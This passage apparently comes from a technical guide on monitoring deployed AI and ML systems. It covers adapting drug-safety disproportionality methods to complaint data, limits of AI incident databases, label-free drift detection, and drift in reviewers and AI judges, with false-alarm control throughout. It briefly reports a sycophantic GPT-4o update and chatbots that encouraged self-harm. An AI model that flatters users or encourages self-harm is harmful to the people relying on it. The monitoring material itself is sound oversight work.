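Complaints can reveal a visible fault within days, even to someone who doesn't know how many people use the system. They are much less likely to reveal that a filter is withholding something, because people rarely report what they never saw. Besides running sequential tests on health records, drug regulators have long collected reports from patients, health workers and manufacturers who suspect that a medicine has caused harm. Patients choose whether to report, while manufacturers often have to.

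### Comparing reports with other reports

Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, describe the three largest collections: FAERS in the United States, EudraVigilance in the European Union and the World Health Organization's VigiBase. Such reports leave out everyone who took a medicine without trouble. As *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains, this means analysts can't calculate a risk from them. Instead, analysts check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug, a method called disproportionality analysis. It starts from a table like this one, with invented numbers:

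| | Seizure reports | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 12 (a) | 388 (b) | 400 |
| All other drugs | 600 (c) | 59,400 (d) | 60,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 3% / 1% = 3.0.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = ad / bc = 3.06.

*Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025) gives the usual 95% confidence interval for the ROR as exp(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)). Here the interval runs from 1.7 to 5.5, and almost all of its width comes from the first cell, which has 12 reports.

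Analysts disagree about when such a result counts as a signal. *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists* requires, among other criteria, at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and an ROR interval entirely above 1. It confirms a signal only if two further measures agree. The rhabdomyolysis study required more than 100 reports. Drug A meets the first study's PRR and ROR criteria but has far fewer reports than the rhabdomyolysis study required.

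### Why Bayesian methods shrink small counts

A single report can produce an enormous ratio. Tan and colleagues give the example of one report where the analyst expected 0.01, which makes the observed count 100 times the expected one. A Bayesian method combines the count with a prior, a starting assumption about how large such ratios usually are. With the simple prior in their example, the estimate becomes

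(1 + 0.5) / (0.01 + 0.5) ≈ 2.9.

The prior works like adding half a report to both the observed and expected counts. It matters much less when there is more data. For example, 100 reports against an expected 1 also give a ratio of 100, but the estimate falls only to 67. The widely used Gamma-Poisson Shrinker estimates its prior from all the drug-reaction pairs in the database, most of which show no real association.

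Shrinkage is useful because regulators screen so many pairs. If 100,000 unrelated pairs had enough reports to test, about 2,500 would have a 95% interval entirely above 1 by chance. *Gender and age variations in neuropsychiatric adverse events of cetirizine and levocetirizine* notes that Bayesian methods produce fewer false positives but may delay the detection of a signal.

### How early the warning comes

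Sensitivity, the share of real harms that a method detects, is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of real harms. *Web-Based Signal Detection Using Medical Forums Data in France* used signals from VigiBase as the standard for judging signals from patient forums, so a forum signal for a real harm that VigiBase had missed would count as false.

Researchers can replay old reports to see when an alarm would have gone off. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, did this with US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They tested whether any of 29 groups, defined by age and sex, had a share of the reports at least two to three times its share of vaccinated people. They set the chance of wrongly flagging any group at 10%. Depending on the test and threshold, an alarm would have gone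 off for men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, between 22 February and 20 April 2021. Studies later confirmed that young men were the most affected group.

When the researchers ran the replay, they already knew to look at myocarditis. They suggest that doctors' case reports in early 2021 could have prompted a real database administrator to look at it too. The order of the reports also mattered. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the fastest test had raised an alarm by the hundredth report in every trial, while the most cautious test had done so in only about 20 of the 100 trials.

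The 2017 change to Levothyrox, a thyroid medicine sold in France, is closer to a software update. The manufacturer began selling the new formula in March, and the press began reporting side effects in July. *AI-based Approach for Safety Signals Detection from Social Networks* (2022) analysed posts on a patient forum and concluded that early signs were detectable from May, two months before the press reports. But this analysis, too, was done when the problem was already known. The phrase "side effects" appeared 8 times in 2016 and 183 times in 2017, with the peak starting in August, after the press coverage began.

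### Missing reports, publicity and masking

Under-reporting distorts these ratios mainly when the reporting rate is unusual for one combination of drug and reaction. If people report only 5% of all reactions to Drug A, both of its cells shrink by the same factor and its ratios stay the same. If people under-report seizures equally for every drug, the ROR also stays the same.

Publicity can cause that. Suppose Drug A is harmless and has 4 seizure reports out of 400, the same 1% share as other drugs. News stories then triple the reporting of seizures after Drug A. Drug A now has 12 seizure reports out of 408, so its PRR is 2.9, almost the same as in the table.

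Masking has the opposite effect. Suppose Drug B is added to the comparison group with 4,000 reports, of which 2,000 are seizures. Seizures now make up 4.1% of the group's reports, so Drug A's PRR falls from 3.0 to 0.74. The signal disappears even though Drug A's own reports haven't changed. An analyst who notices the problem can restore the signal by leaving Drug B out of the comparison.

### A table of model versions and complaints

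An AI operator can replace drugs with model versions and reactions with types of complaint. Suppose the filter's operator switches from version 1 to version 2 and counts complaints in the month before and the month after:

| | Spam in the inbox | Wanted mail missing | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 600 | 60 | 340 | 1,000 |
| Version 2 | 900 | 60 | 340 | 1,300 |

For spam complaints, the ROR is 1.5 but the PRR is only 1.15. The two ratios are close for rare drug reactions, but they diverge when one type of complaint is common. The ROR is more useful here because it matches the 50% rise in spam complaints relative to all others. The share of complaints about missing mail falls from 6% to 4.6%, even though their number hasn't changed. This drop is another case of masking and doesn't indicate an improvement.

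These ratios can show that the mix of complaints has changed even if the number of uses is unknown. Growth alone wouldn't change the mix, because 50% more use should raise every column by 50%. But the ratios also wouldn't reveal a version that made every type of fault twice as common. The total is no more conclusive, because it could have risen through more use, more faults per use or a greater readiness to complain. A new spam campaign in the second month could also explain the table without any fault in version 2.

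Unlike drug regulators, the operator can count every use and calculate complaints per million items. In an A/B test, publicity and spam campaigns should affect both versions about equally.

If an outsider knows only each version's share of use, a result that Dai and colleagues proved for groups of people gives a lower limit on a version's fault rate relative to the average. Suppose version 2 handles 30% of uses but receives 60% of complaints, twice its share. If its users report at most 1.5 times as many complaints per fault as the average user, its fault rate is at least 1.33 times the average (2 / 1.5). If they might report twice as many, the complaints no longer show that version 2 is worse than average.

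### Algorithmovigilance

In 2021, the medical informatics professor Peter Embí proposed the name "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring health care algorithms as regulators monitor drugs. Embí (2024) defines it as the scientific work of evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. The Regenstrief Institute, in its account of the original article, quotes him as saying this is needed because new data, new settings and new ways of working with a tool can make a helpful algorithm harmful.

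In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (2024), Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues divide the monitoring of medical AI into five tasks: evaluation after approval, case reports, shared data standards, investigation of causes, and publication of known problems. They argue that patients, clinicians and developers should all be able to report an error, and that each report should record the system's version, the software around it and the events leading up to the error. Automatic logs often lack that clinical context.

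The comparison with drug reactions is especially useful for investigating causes. Doctors sometimes stop a drug to see whether a reaction goes away, then give it again to see whether it returns. Balendran and colleagues suggest reproducing an AI error and removing parts of the system one at a time to find the source. This is safer than giving a patient a suspect drug again, and engineers can repeat it as often as they like.

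Critics have mostly questioned how hospitals would put this into practice. A guest column in Clinical Leader (2026) argues that many organisations have lacked a practical model for applying such ideas in daily work. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, propose a different model, in which hospital quality-improvement units monitor and update algorithms. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* addresses part of the gap by calling for a written plan before deployment that sets a baseline, alert thresholds and criteria for withdrawing the system, and names the people responsible.

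A complaints table also needs reports that identify the version. A hospital can require this, but public databases of AI failures rarely include it.

### What the public databases contain

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 related reports in October 2025. It draws on press coverage, and its *Initial Collection Methodology* describes the contents as "public incidents", not a complete record. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the first ten months of 2025 brought more incidents than all of 2024. An editor of the database told Booth that growing media attention explained part of the rise.

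In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) show how hard it is to count harms from entries in an incident database. They searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but their estimate of the harms in those 12 ranged from about 10,000 to 110,000. Six of the 12 described individual cases, which account for almost none of that total. The others were safety tests and composite accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

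In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the database against a more complete record. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision. Between January 2019 and February 2025, these reports peaked at 22 in a month, while the database never recorded more than 4 self-driving incidents in a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12. When the researchers used each series to classify the state of the risk, from rare to widespread, the results agreed in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance. A change-detection method found five shifts in the mandatory reports and three in the database, and only two coincided.

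Some of this mismatch arises because the database also includes incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. Even so, the result is a reason not to run a control chart on news-based counts, because a shift in the chart may reflect what journalists chose to cover.

There appears to be no published disproportionality analysis of AI incident databases, and the data would make one difficult. If 1,200 incidents were spread over 50 developers and 20 types of harm, each combination of developer and harm would average 1.2 incidents, fewer than the three that drug-safety analysts commonly require. Booth reports that the developer is unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that the public databases lack activity logs and system details, so analysts can't sort incidents by model version. *From Incidents to Insights*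 (2025), which examined 962 incidents, acknowledges that the database has fallen short as a source of technical lessons and uses it to study how companies, victims and lawmakers respond to harm.

Companies have better data but little reason to share it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), the database's founder, writes that a detailed record of harms could help people sue the company that keeps it. Many companies instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports. Building a version-by-complaint table requires these records, which outsiders usually can't see.

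### Faults that nobody notices

Complaints helped expose the Claude bugs and the flattering GPT-4o update because users could see the bad answers. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the flattery was also easy to share, since it affected many kinds of user and made for funny or alarming posts. At about the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises that seemed linked to long conversations with ChatGPT. Those accounts didn't lead to a comparable public response from OpenAI, though that problem was probably also harder to fix.

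Dai and colleagues propose permanent systems that collect individual reports about a particular AI product and analyse them together. They know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Mozilla ran a temporary one in 2020 and 2021, which let people use a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected. But because viewers could only report videos they had seen, the reports couldn't reveal useful videos that the recommender had stopped showing.

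In the running example, with the earlier mix of a quarter spam and the same error rates of 5% for spam and 1% for legitimate mail, the filter makes 12,500 visible mistakes (spam let through) and 7,500 hidden ones (legitimate mail blocked) a day. Suppose that users notice every spam message in their inbox but only 2% of wrongly blocked messages, and complain about one in 1,000 of the mistakes they notice. The operator would then receive about 12 complaints a day about spam and about one a week about missing mail.

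If either type of mistake doubles, so do the complaints about it. With the same threshold of 13.8, a chart of spam complaints would detect the change in about three days. A chart of missing-mail complaints would take about eight months, and by then the filter would have blocked an extra 1.8 million legitimate messages. A chart of wrongly blocked messages in the 500 daily audits would detect the same change in about nine days, because reviewers check messages whether or not anyone has noticed they are missing.

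The operator could make hidden mistakes easier to notice by regularly sending users a list of blocked messages. If users then noticed 20% of these mistakes instead of 2%, the eight months would shrink to about 24 days. Complaints would also increase tenfold even if the filter hadn't changed, so the operator would need to record a new baseline first.

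## What can be measured when correct answers arrive late or never?

A random audit finds mistakes that nobody complains about, but only if the reviewer can tell what the correct answer was. For a spam filter, the reviewer can usually tell by briefly reading the message. If a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, nobody can know until the 30 days are over, and a doctor who acts on the prediction may change the outcome. Operators therefore also track quantities they can measure sooner or more easily, each of which misses some kinds of change.

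| What the monitor watches | Cost | Lag | Changes it can detect | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed outcomes | Low if the operator already records them | Days to years | Falls in accuracy on cases with a known outcome | Errors where the outcome is unknown or the system has altered it |
| Audit sample | Reviewers' time for every item | Hours or days | Falls in accuracy that reviewers can recognise | Very rare faults, and errors that reviewers also make |
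| Fixed test items | Labelling once, then very little | Time until the next test | Changes to the system itself | New kinds of input and changed correct answers |
| Disagreement between models | Running extra models | Almost none | Unfamiliar inputs on which the models differ | Errors that all the models share |
| Scores from an AI judge | Computing for every item | Minutes | Faults that the judge can recognise, including rare ones | Errors that the judge shares |
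| Inputs alone | Very low | Almost none | New kinds of input | Changes to the system or to the correct answers |

When correct answers arrive late, detection is delayed by the same amount. If the correct answers for the filter in the running example arrived 30 days late, detecting a rise in its error rate from 2% to 2.5% would take 77 days instead of 47, and the filter would make another 150,000 mistakes beyond those expected at the 2% rate.

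Fixed test items avoid the lag because the operator already has the answers. For example, the operator could put the same 1,000 old messages through the filter every night. If the filter always treats identical messages identically, one changed decision shows that someone has altered the system. Outsiders can probe a hosted model in a similar way. But the old messages don't include this month's spam, so the nightly score can stay perfect while the filter gets worse at its job. If the audits show more errors and the nightly score hasn't changed, the cause is probably a change in the incoming mail.

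An AI judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs, can detect drift despite poor accuracy if it grades enough items. Suppose a judge catches 80% of the filter's mistakes but also marks 5% of its correct decisions as mistakes. When the true error rate rises from 2% to 2.5%, the share of decisions marked as mistakes rises only from 6.5% to about 6.9%. Detecting this rise would take about 243 days at 500 items a day, but about three days at 50,000 items a day, with no more false alarms per year than at the smaller volume. This calculation assumes that the judge's error rates stay constant.

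### Why changed inputs are a poor guide to harm

Inputs are the easiest thing to monitor, but a change in them may be harmless, and accuracy can fall even when they barely change. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of automated comment moderation, explains that the words and targets of abuse change often, while moderators' idea of what counts as abuse stays the same. An input monitor would react to each new slang term or politician's name, even if the moderation model still handled them well. It would miss concept drift, such as a change in the moderators' idea of abuse.

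In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then ran it on later records in half-year blocks. The data shifted over time but the model's performance hardly fell, and their detection method raised fewer unnecessary alarms than the detectors they compared it with.

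Detectors can also miss a change that lowers accuracy. Image classifiers trained on a set of photographs called CIFAR-10 make more mistakes on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set collected to resemble it. Nguyen and colleagues gave each detector 50 photographs at a time and allowed a 10% false alarm rate. Five detectors designed to find changed data raised an alarm in only 4% to 12% of tests, about as often as they might by chance.

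A small decline in the filter's accuracy would be equally hard to detect from its inputs. If a new scam makes up 0.5% of all mail and the filter misses every copy, its error rate rises from 2% to about 2.5%, but the other 99.5% of the mail looks the same as before.

### Predicting which answers are wrong

A monitor can instead estimate how often the system is wrong. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) proposes training a second model to predict the first model's errors. Predicting errors can be easier than the original task. If a spam filter does badly on short messages in one language, the second model only has to learn to recognise such messages, without knowing which of them are spam.

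The second model is good enough if it tends to give worse errors higher scores, even if it doesn't predict the size of each error accurately. The operator uses data with known answers to choose a cut-off score above which at least 80% of items have large errors. The monitor tracks the share of new items above the cut-off. It raises an alarm when a cautious low estimate of the share with large errors exceeds a cautious high estimate of the original share. The method's limit on false alarms covers the whole monitoring period, however often the operator checks.

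Amoukou and colleagues tested it on more than 7,000 artificial shifts in data on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. They removed most cases of one kind from the training data and gradually brought them back during monitoring. The method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% false alarms. But the experiment counted a shift as harmful only if the same test would have raised an alarm when given the true errors. The 83% is therefore a share of the shifts the test could detect with the correct answers, and it excludes declines too small for the test to detect even then.

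A second experiment counted any increase in the model's error as harmful, a more natural standard. Models trained on one US state's 2014 census data predicted whether people in other states and years earned more than $50,000. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. It detected those shifts an average of 427 people after they occurred, a figure that excludes the shifts it missed.

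The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the share of items that the second model wrongly flags does not rise. Amoukou and colleagues found that this condition held in only about half of their cases, although the increase in the others was often less than 0.01. That was small in their experiments, but 0.01 is one percentage point, twice the rise that the filter's operator wants to detect. The test also averages over all the data since monitoring began, so, like the MaxSPRT used for vaccines, it would be slow to detect a decline that started after a year of normal operation.

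### Watching for disagreement

Nguyen and colleagues' method, D3M, relies on disagreement among slightly different versions of a model. Because the training data are limited, these versions fit them about equally well. They mostly agree on familiar inputs but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

D3M has three steps:

1. Train a model whose last layer represents a range of plausible versions instead of a single one.
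2. Draw many versions, run them on batches of normal data and record the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main model. Repeating this shows how high the rate normally gets.
3. Do the same with each new batch, and raise an alarm if the highest disagreement is above, for example, 90% of the normal values.

The table shows how often four methods detected a real decline using 50 unlabelled items, with a false alarm rate of 10%. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, needs the original training data and has to retrain models during monitoring. The last row is for a classifier meant to tell old inputs from new ones.

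| Method | Heart disease, different hospitals | CIFAR-10.1 photographs | Tissue slides, different hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Deep ensemble (several separately trained models) | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Classifier of old and new inputs | 98% | 4% | 59% |

The disagreement methods were more consistent than the input classifier, though the classifier was best on the heart disease data. D3M's results also varied between training runs. Its 69% for heart disease is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, so an operator who trains the monitor once could get a much worse result. The 10% false alarm rate applies to each batch, so weekly batches would cause about five false alarms a year.

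D3M assumes that the correct answers stay the same and only the inputs change. If moderators redefine abuse, all the versions can keep agreeing on the old definition. The evidence that D3M ignores harmless changes comes from experiments, because the condition in its theorem is never met when the inputs have changed. Nguyen and colleagues prove that higher disagreement implies lower accuracy if the rise in disagreement is at least twice the distance between the old and new inputs (the largest difference in any event's probability between the two). But disagreement between two fixed models is itself such an event, so its rise can't exceed that distance.

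Given these limits, a label-free alarm is most useful as a reason to collect labels. If the filter's operator responded to an alarm by auditing 5,000 items a day, five days of audits would provide about as much evidence as 47 days at the normal rate.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

Waiting for outcomes doesn't help if the system has changed them. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of sepsis, and 30 would develop it without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100, the treatment prevents two-thirds of the cases, and only 10 fall ill. Compared with these outcomes, the model would appear to overstate the risk threefold. If the doctors later trust the model less and treat only half of a similar group, 20 will fall ill. The observed rate of sepsis would double, although neither the model nor the patients' underlying risk had changed.

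*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that looking only at untreated patients, an obvious remedy, can still mislead. ("Performativity" means that predictions alter what they predict.) Untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks, and the mix of risks among them changes whenever doctors change whom they treat. The overall error rate can therefore change for reasons unrelated to the model.

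Feng and colleagues instead compare patients with the same predicted risk. Among untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30% should fall ill, however many similar patients the doctors treated. This works if treatment decisions depend only on the predicted risk, or on other recorded facts that the monitor takes into account. If doctors use information that isn't in the record, such as how ill a patient looks, the comparison is biased, but it can still reveal a change if the bias stays constant.

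The correction can't replace missing data. In simulations where the model became less accurate mainly for high-risk patients, detection took longer when doctors trusted the model more. Feng and colleagues also tried the common alternative of giving extra weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. When trust was high, this method detected nothing, because doctors treated nearly all high-risk patients. When the decline affected patients at both ends of the risk scale, trust made little difference, because doctors still left the low-risk patients untreated.

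The paper states that monitoring without any correction "can significantly delay detection", but does not quantify the delay. Its simulation of an uncorrected chart shows a different problem, a large increase in false alarms after doctors' trust suddenly rises.

Lorden's formula gives a rough estimate of how much treatment alone can delay detection, even with the correct comparison. Suppose a hospital's model flags ten patients a day with a predicted risk of 30%, and their true untreated risk rises to 40%. With one false alarm per 1,000 days, a chart would detect the rise in about 41 days if none of the patients received extra treatment. If doctors treated nine of the ten, leaving one untreated patient a day for the chart, detection would take about 306 days.

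Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, compared an uncorrected chart with six corrected ones. They simulated a model that predicts hospital readmission and let doctors respond to its predictions by scheduling a follow-up appointment. The uncorrected chart was "highly erratic" across 12 scenarios. It detected the change fastest when the model got worse for everyone, but partly because its measure of accuracy had already dropped when doctors began to use the model. In other scenarios it was among the slowest. The study plots the share of alarms over time but doesn't give a single figure for the difference in delay.

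The best corrected charts looked for groups of patients whose predicted risks were too extreme. Three of the six charts used data from patients randomly assigned to follow-up, which removes the doctors' influence. Random assignment sped up detection when the model got worse for patients with follow-up, because doctors chose follow-up less often. It slowed detection when the model got worse for patients without follow-up, because there were fewer of them to observe. Such an experiment would therefore help a hospital only in some cases, and it also raises ethical problems.

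The filter has a milder version of the problem, because users' corrections and complaints come almost entirely from mail that got through. But blocking a message doesn't change whether it was spam, so reviewers can still recognise legitimate messages that were blocked, whereas nobody can examine a treated patient and find out what would have happened without treatment. At the earlier error rates, and with spam making up a quarter of all mail, the 500 daily audits include about 122 blocked messages, of which about four are legitimate.

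### When reviewers change their standards

An audit compares the system's outputs with reviewers' judgments, so a change in how reviewers judge looks like a change in the system. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) calls this change in reviewers' judgments annotation drift and reports that it happens naturally as team members leave and others replace them. Revised reviewer instructions can cause a larger jump.

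Even the same person can judge differently on different days. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two people labelled passages as annoying or not. One labelled 5.6% of recent passages annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was done on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. The passages were in random order, so differences in the material are unlikely to explain the change.

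If the filter's reviewers became stricter by the same proportion, the recorded error rate would jump from 2% to about 3.6%. The chart would raise an alarm in about five days, even though nothing was wrong with the filter.

The study also included 80 hidden repeat items to check each person's consistency. This person gave 67 of them the same label both times and changed only two to "annoying". A check of that size can easily miss a rise of 4.4 points, which would change only three or four labels out of 80.

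Reviewers can also tire within a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 images and were 94.9% accurate on average. Between the first and second halves, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 of them. If everyone were equally accurate, chance would produce only one or two drops that large. Some of the 18 seem to have stopped paying attention, but others passed the attention checks and declined gradually. Such workers were rare, so an operator can limit the damage by spreading each day's audits over several reviewers.

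### AI judges change too

A new version of an AI judge can change every score at once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested this with student essays that people had already graded. Before seeing the results, the researchers predicted that updates would make judges stricter or more lenient while their agreement with human graders stayed about the same. All five version changes altered how strict the judge was, but four also clearly changed its agreement with human graders.

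The direction of the change was unpredictable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, agreement rose by roughly 0.03 to 0.06 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, then fell by 0.09 to 0.13 when Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5. An operator can't assume that a newer judge is better, or that an adjustment that worked for the last update will work for the next one.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the judge of a fixed set of proposals. The new judge gave 93% of the proposals an identical score, leaving them tied, and 59% of the top 30% changed, compared with about 70% if the new top group had been chosen at random. Since only 7% of the proposals had a different score, at least three-quarters of the new top group must have come from the tied ones. Rescaling the new scores cannot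 separate tied proposals.

Even a small change in the judge would be a serious problem for the filter, because it could look like a larger decline than a real one. If the judge from the earlier example starts to mark 5.5% of correct decisions as mistakes instead of 5%, the recorded error rate rises by about 0.49 percentage points. If the filter's true error rate rises by half a point while the judge stays the same, the recorded rate rises by only about 0.38 points.

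### Checking the judge against frozen cases

Medical laboratories handle this problem by regularly measuring control samples whose values they already know. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes the equivalent for AI judges, a fixed "anchor set" of items that people label before monitoring starts. The judge rescores these items at intervals. The items and labels don't change, so a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. If scores for new outputs get worse while scores for the anchor set stay the same, the judge has probably not changed.

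The anchor set must be large enough to reveal a change that matters. With 1,000 correct filter decisions in the set, the judge in the example would mark about 50 as mistakes before its change and 55 afterwards. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same item, five extra marks are clear evidence that it changed. If its answers vary from run to run, chance alone can move the count by up to 7 in a typical run, so the operator needs a larger set or repeated scoring.

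A frozen anchor set can't reveal every failure of a judge. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" for a judge that stays the same but agrees less with people because the cases or the rules have changed. Such a judge would score the anchor set as accurately as before while misjudging a new type of scam. To catch this, the operator needs recent items with human labels, which the daily audits already provide. Running the judge on the 500 audited items shows how well it agrees with reviewers on current mail, without taking more of their time.

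## How can false alarms be limited when many signals are watched?

An operator who runs 200 independent charts, each averaging one false alarm in 1,000 days, will get a false alarm about every five days. A filter that handles ten kinds of mail in 20 languages already has 200 combinations to watch. If the charts overlap because they use the same items, the average rate stays the same, but the alarms tend to come in bursts.

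The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowance for false alarms equally among the charts. For all 200 together to average one false alarm in 1,000 days, each must average one in 200,000 days. Each chart's run length becomes 200 times as long, but the detection delay grows much less because it depends on the logarithm of the run length. In the running example, the threshold rises from 13.8 to 19.1, and detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 2.5% takes 65 days instead of 47, provided every chart can use all 500 daily audits. If the audits are divided among the charts instead, each chart gets 2.5 a day and would need about 35 years to detect the same rise.

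### Five common detectors

In the ICLR workshop paper *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five widely used drift detectors once a day for 30 simulated days. Each day's batch was a random sample from the same census data as the reference set, so every alarm was false. The population stability index (PSI) and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test check one feature at a time, PSI by comparing histograms and KS by comparing full distributions. MMD and LSDD compare all 14 features together, and adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new records from old ones. In a separate test, Singh gradually shifted people's ages by up to 20 years, using 200 records a day.

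| Detector | False alarm days in 30, 50 records a day | 100 records a day | 200 records a day | Share of drift days detected, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 84% |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 46% |

PSI did badly on small batches because its usual threshold of 0.2 ignores batch size. Fifty records spread over ten histogram bars leave about five per bar, so chance alone changes the histogram's shape a great deal. MMD raised almost no false alarms but missed every shift. The averages come from only five runs, so an average of 0.2 false alarms per run means one false alarm across all five, or 150 days.

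Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms and made the detectors less sensitive. But the paper's detailed results list identical false alarm counts with and without the correction, so they can't show how large the effect was. The uncorrected KS counts are also surprisingly low, since testing 14 independent features at the 5% level each should produce at least one false alarm on about 15 days in 30. The software may have already applied a correction in both versions.

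Even a working correction for 14 features would allow a false alarm on 5% of days, or about 18 a year, because it adjusts for the number of features but not the number of days. To average one false alarm in 1,000 days, each feature's daily test would need a significance level of about 1 in 14,000.

### Limiting the share of false reports

A faulty release may affect many charts at once. In a list of 20 charts that seem to have changed, the operator may accept one wrong entry. The false discovery rate is the expected share of wrong entries in such a list. As *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* points out, controlling each chart's average run length limits the number of false alarms but not their share of all alarms.

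The false discovery rate is hard to control over time. Even when nothing has changed, any chart with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm. If the operator acts on that first alarm, every entry on the list will be false, however long the alarm took to appear. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, therefore let the permitted rate grow with the expected length of monitoring. For example, the operator can limit it to 5% for any report made within 400 time steps.

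Their method keeps a Shiryaev-Roberts total for each chart and lowers the threshold when several totals are high. With 100 charts and that 5% limit, a chart needs a total of 800,000 to be reported alone. If ten charts qualify together, each needs only 80,000, and if 50 do, each needs 16,000. In simulations, Dandapanthula and Ramdas measured how long it took to flag 80% of the charts that had changed:

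| Method | Chance of any false alarm in 400 steps | Delay, 10 of 100 charts change | Delay, 50 of 100 charts change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts, no correction for their number | 97% | 61 steps | 68 steps |
| Bonferroni | 3% | 104 steps | 112 steps |
| False discovery rate | 3% | 85 steps | 77 steps |

The advantage over Bonferroni grows as a fault affects more charts, and is small if faults usually affect a single chart. An older method kept the false discovery rate below 5% at any time chosen in advance, but not at the time of its first report. In a test where half the charts changed at step 251, an average of 82% of the charts flagged in that first report were false alarms.

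### Fair bets

All these corrections depend on knowing how often a single chart raises false alarms, which usually requires a model of normal data. Betting methods can limit false alarms with much weaker assumptions.

Suppose a bettor can stake money on each audited item before the reviewer checks it. For every unit staked, the bet wins 0.98 if the item is an error and loses 0.02 if it is correct. At the normal error rate of 2%, the average return is 0.02 × 0.98 − 0.98 × 0.02 = 0, so the bet is fair and no betting strategy makes money on average. If the error rate rises to 2.5%, the average return becomes +0.005 per unit staked, and a bettor who keeps staking a suitable share of their money will tend to get richer.

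Since the change could begin at any item, a new bettor joins with one unit at each item. They all stake the same share, so their total money follows

M(t) = (1 + M(t−1)) × (1 + stake × return), with M(0) = 0.

The alarm goes off when M(t) reaches 1/a. The proof that this gives an average run length of at least 1/a takes three steps:

1. After t items, the bettors have brought in t units between them.
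2. While nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the total at the alarm is on average no more than the money brought in by then. That amount equals the number of items, and its average is the average run length.
3. The total at the alarm is at least 1/a, so the average run length is at least 1/a as well.

With a stake of 25.5%, an error multiplies each bettor's money by 1.25 and a correct decision multiplies it by 0.995. These are the likelihood ratios for a rise from 2% to 2.5%, so the recursion reproduces the Shiryaev-Roberts chart exactly. But the proof requires only that the bets are fair. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) used this in *E-detectors* to define a much wider class of monitors. An e-detector is any running total that never falls below zero and whose expected value, whenever monitoring stops, is at most the expected number of observations so far.

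Shin and colleagues tried the idea on the scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that the team normally lost by at least one point on average and that no game had a margin above 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000, false alarms would be at least 1,000 games apart on average, or more than ten seasons. The alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned to the team.

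### Learning what to bet on

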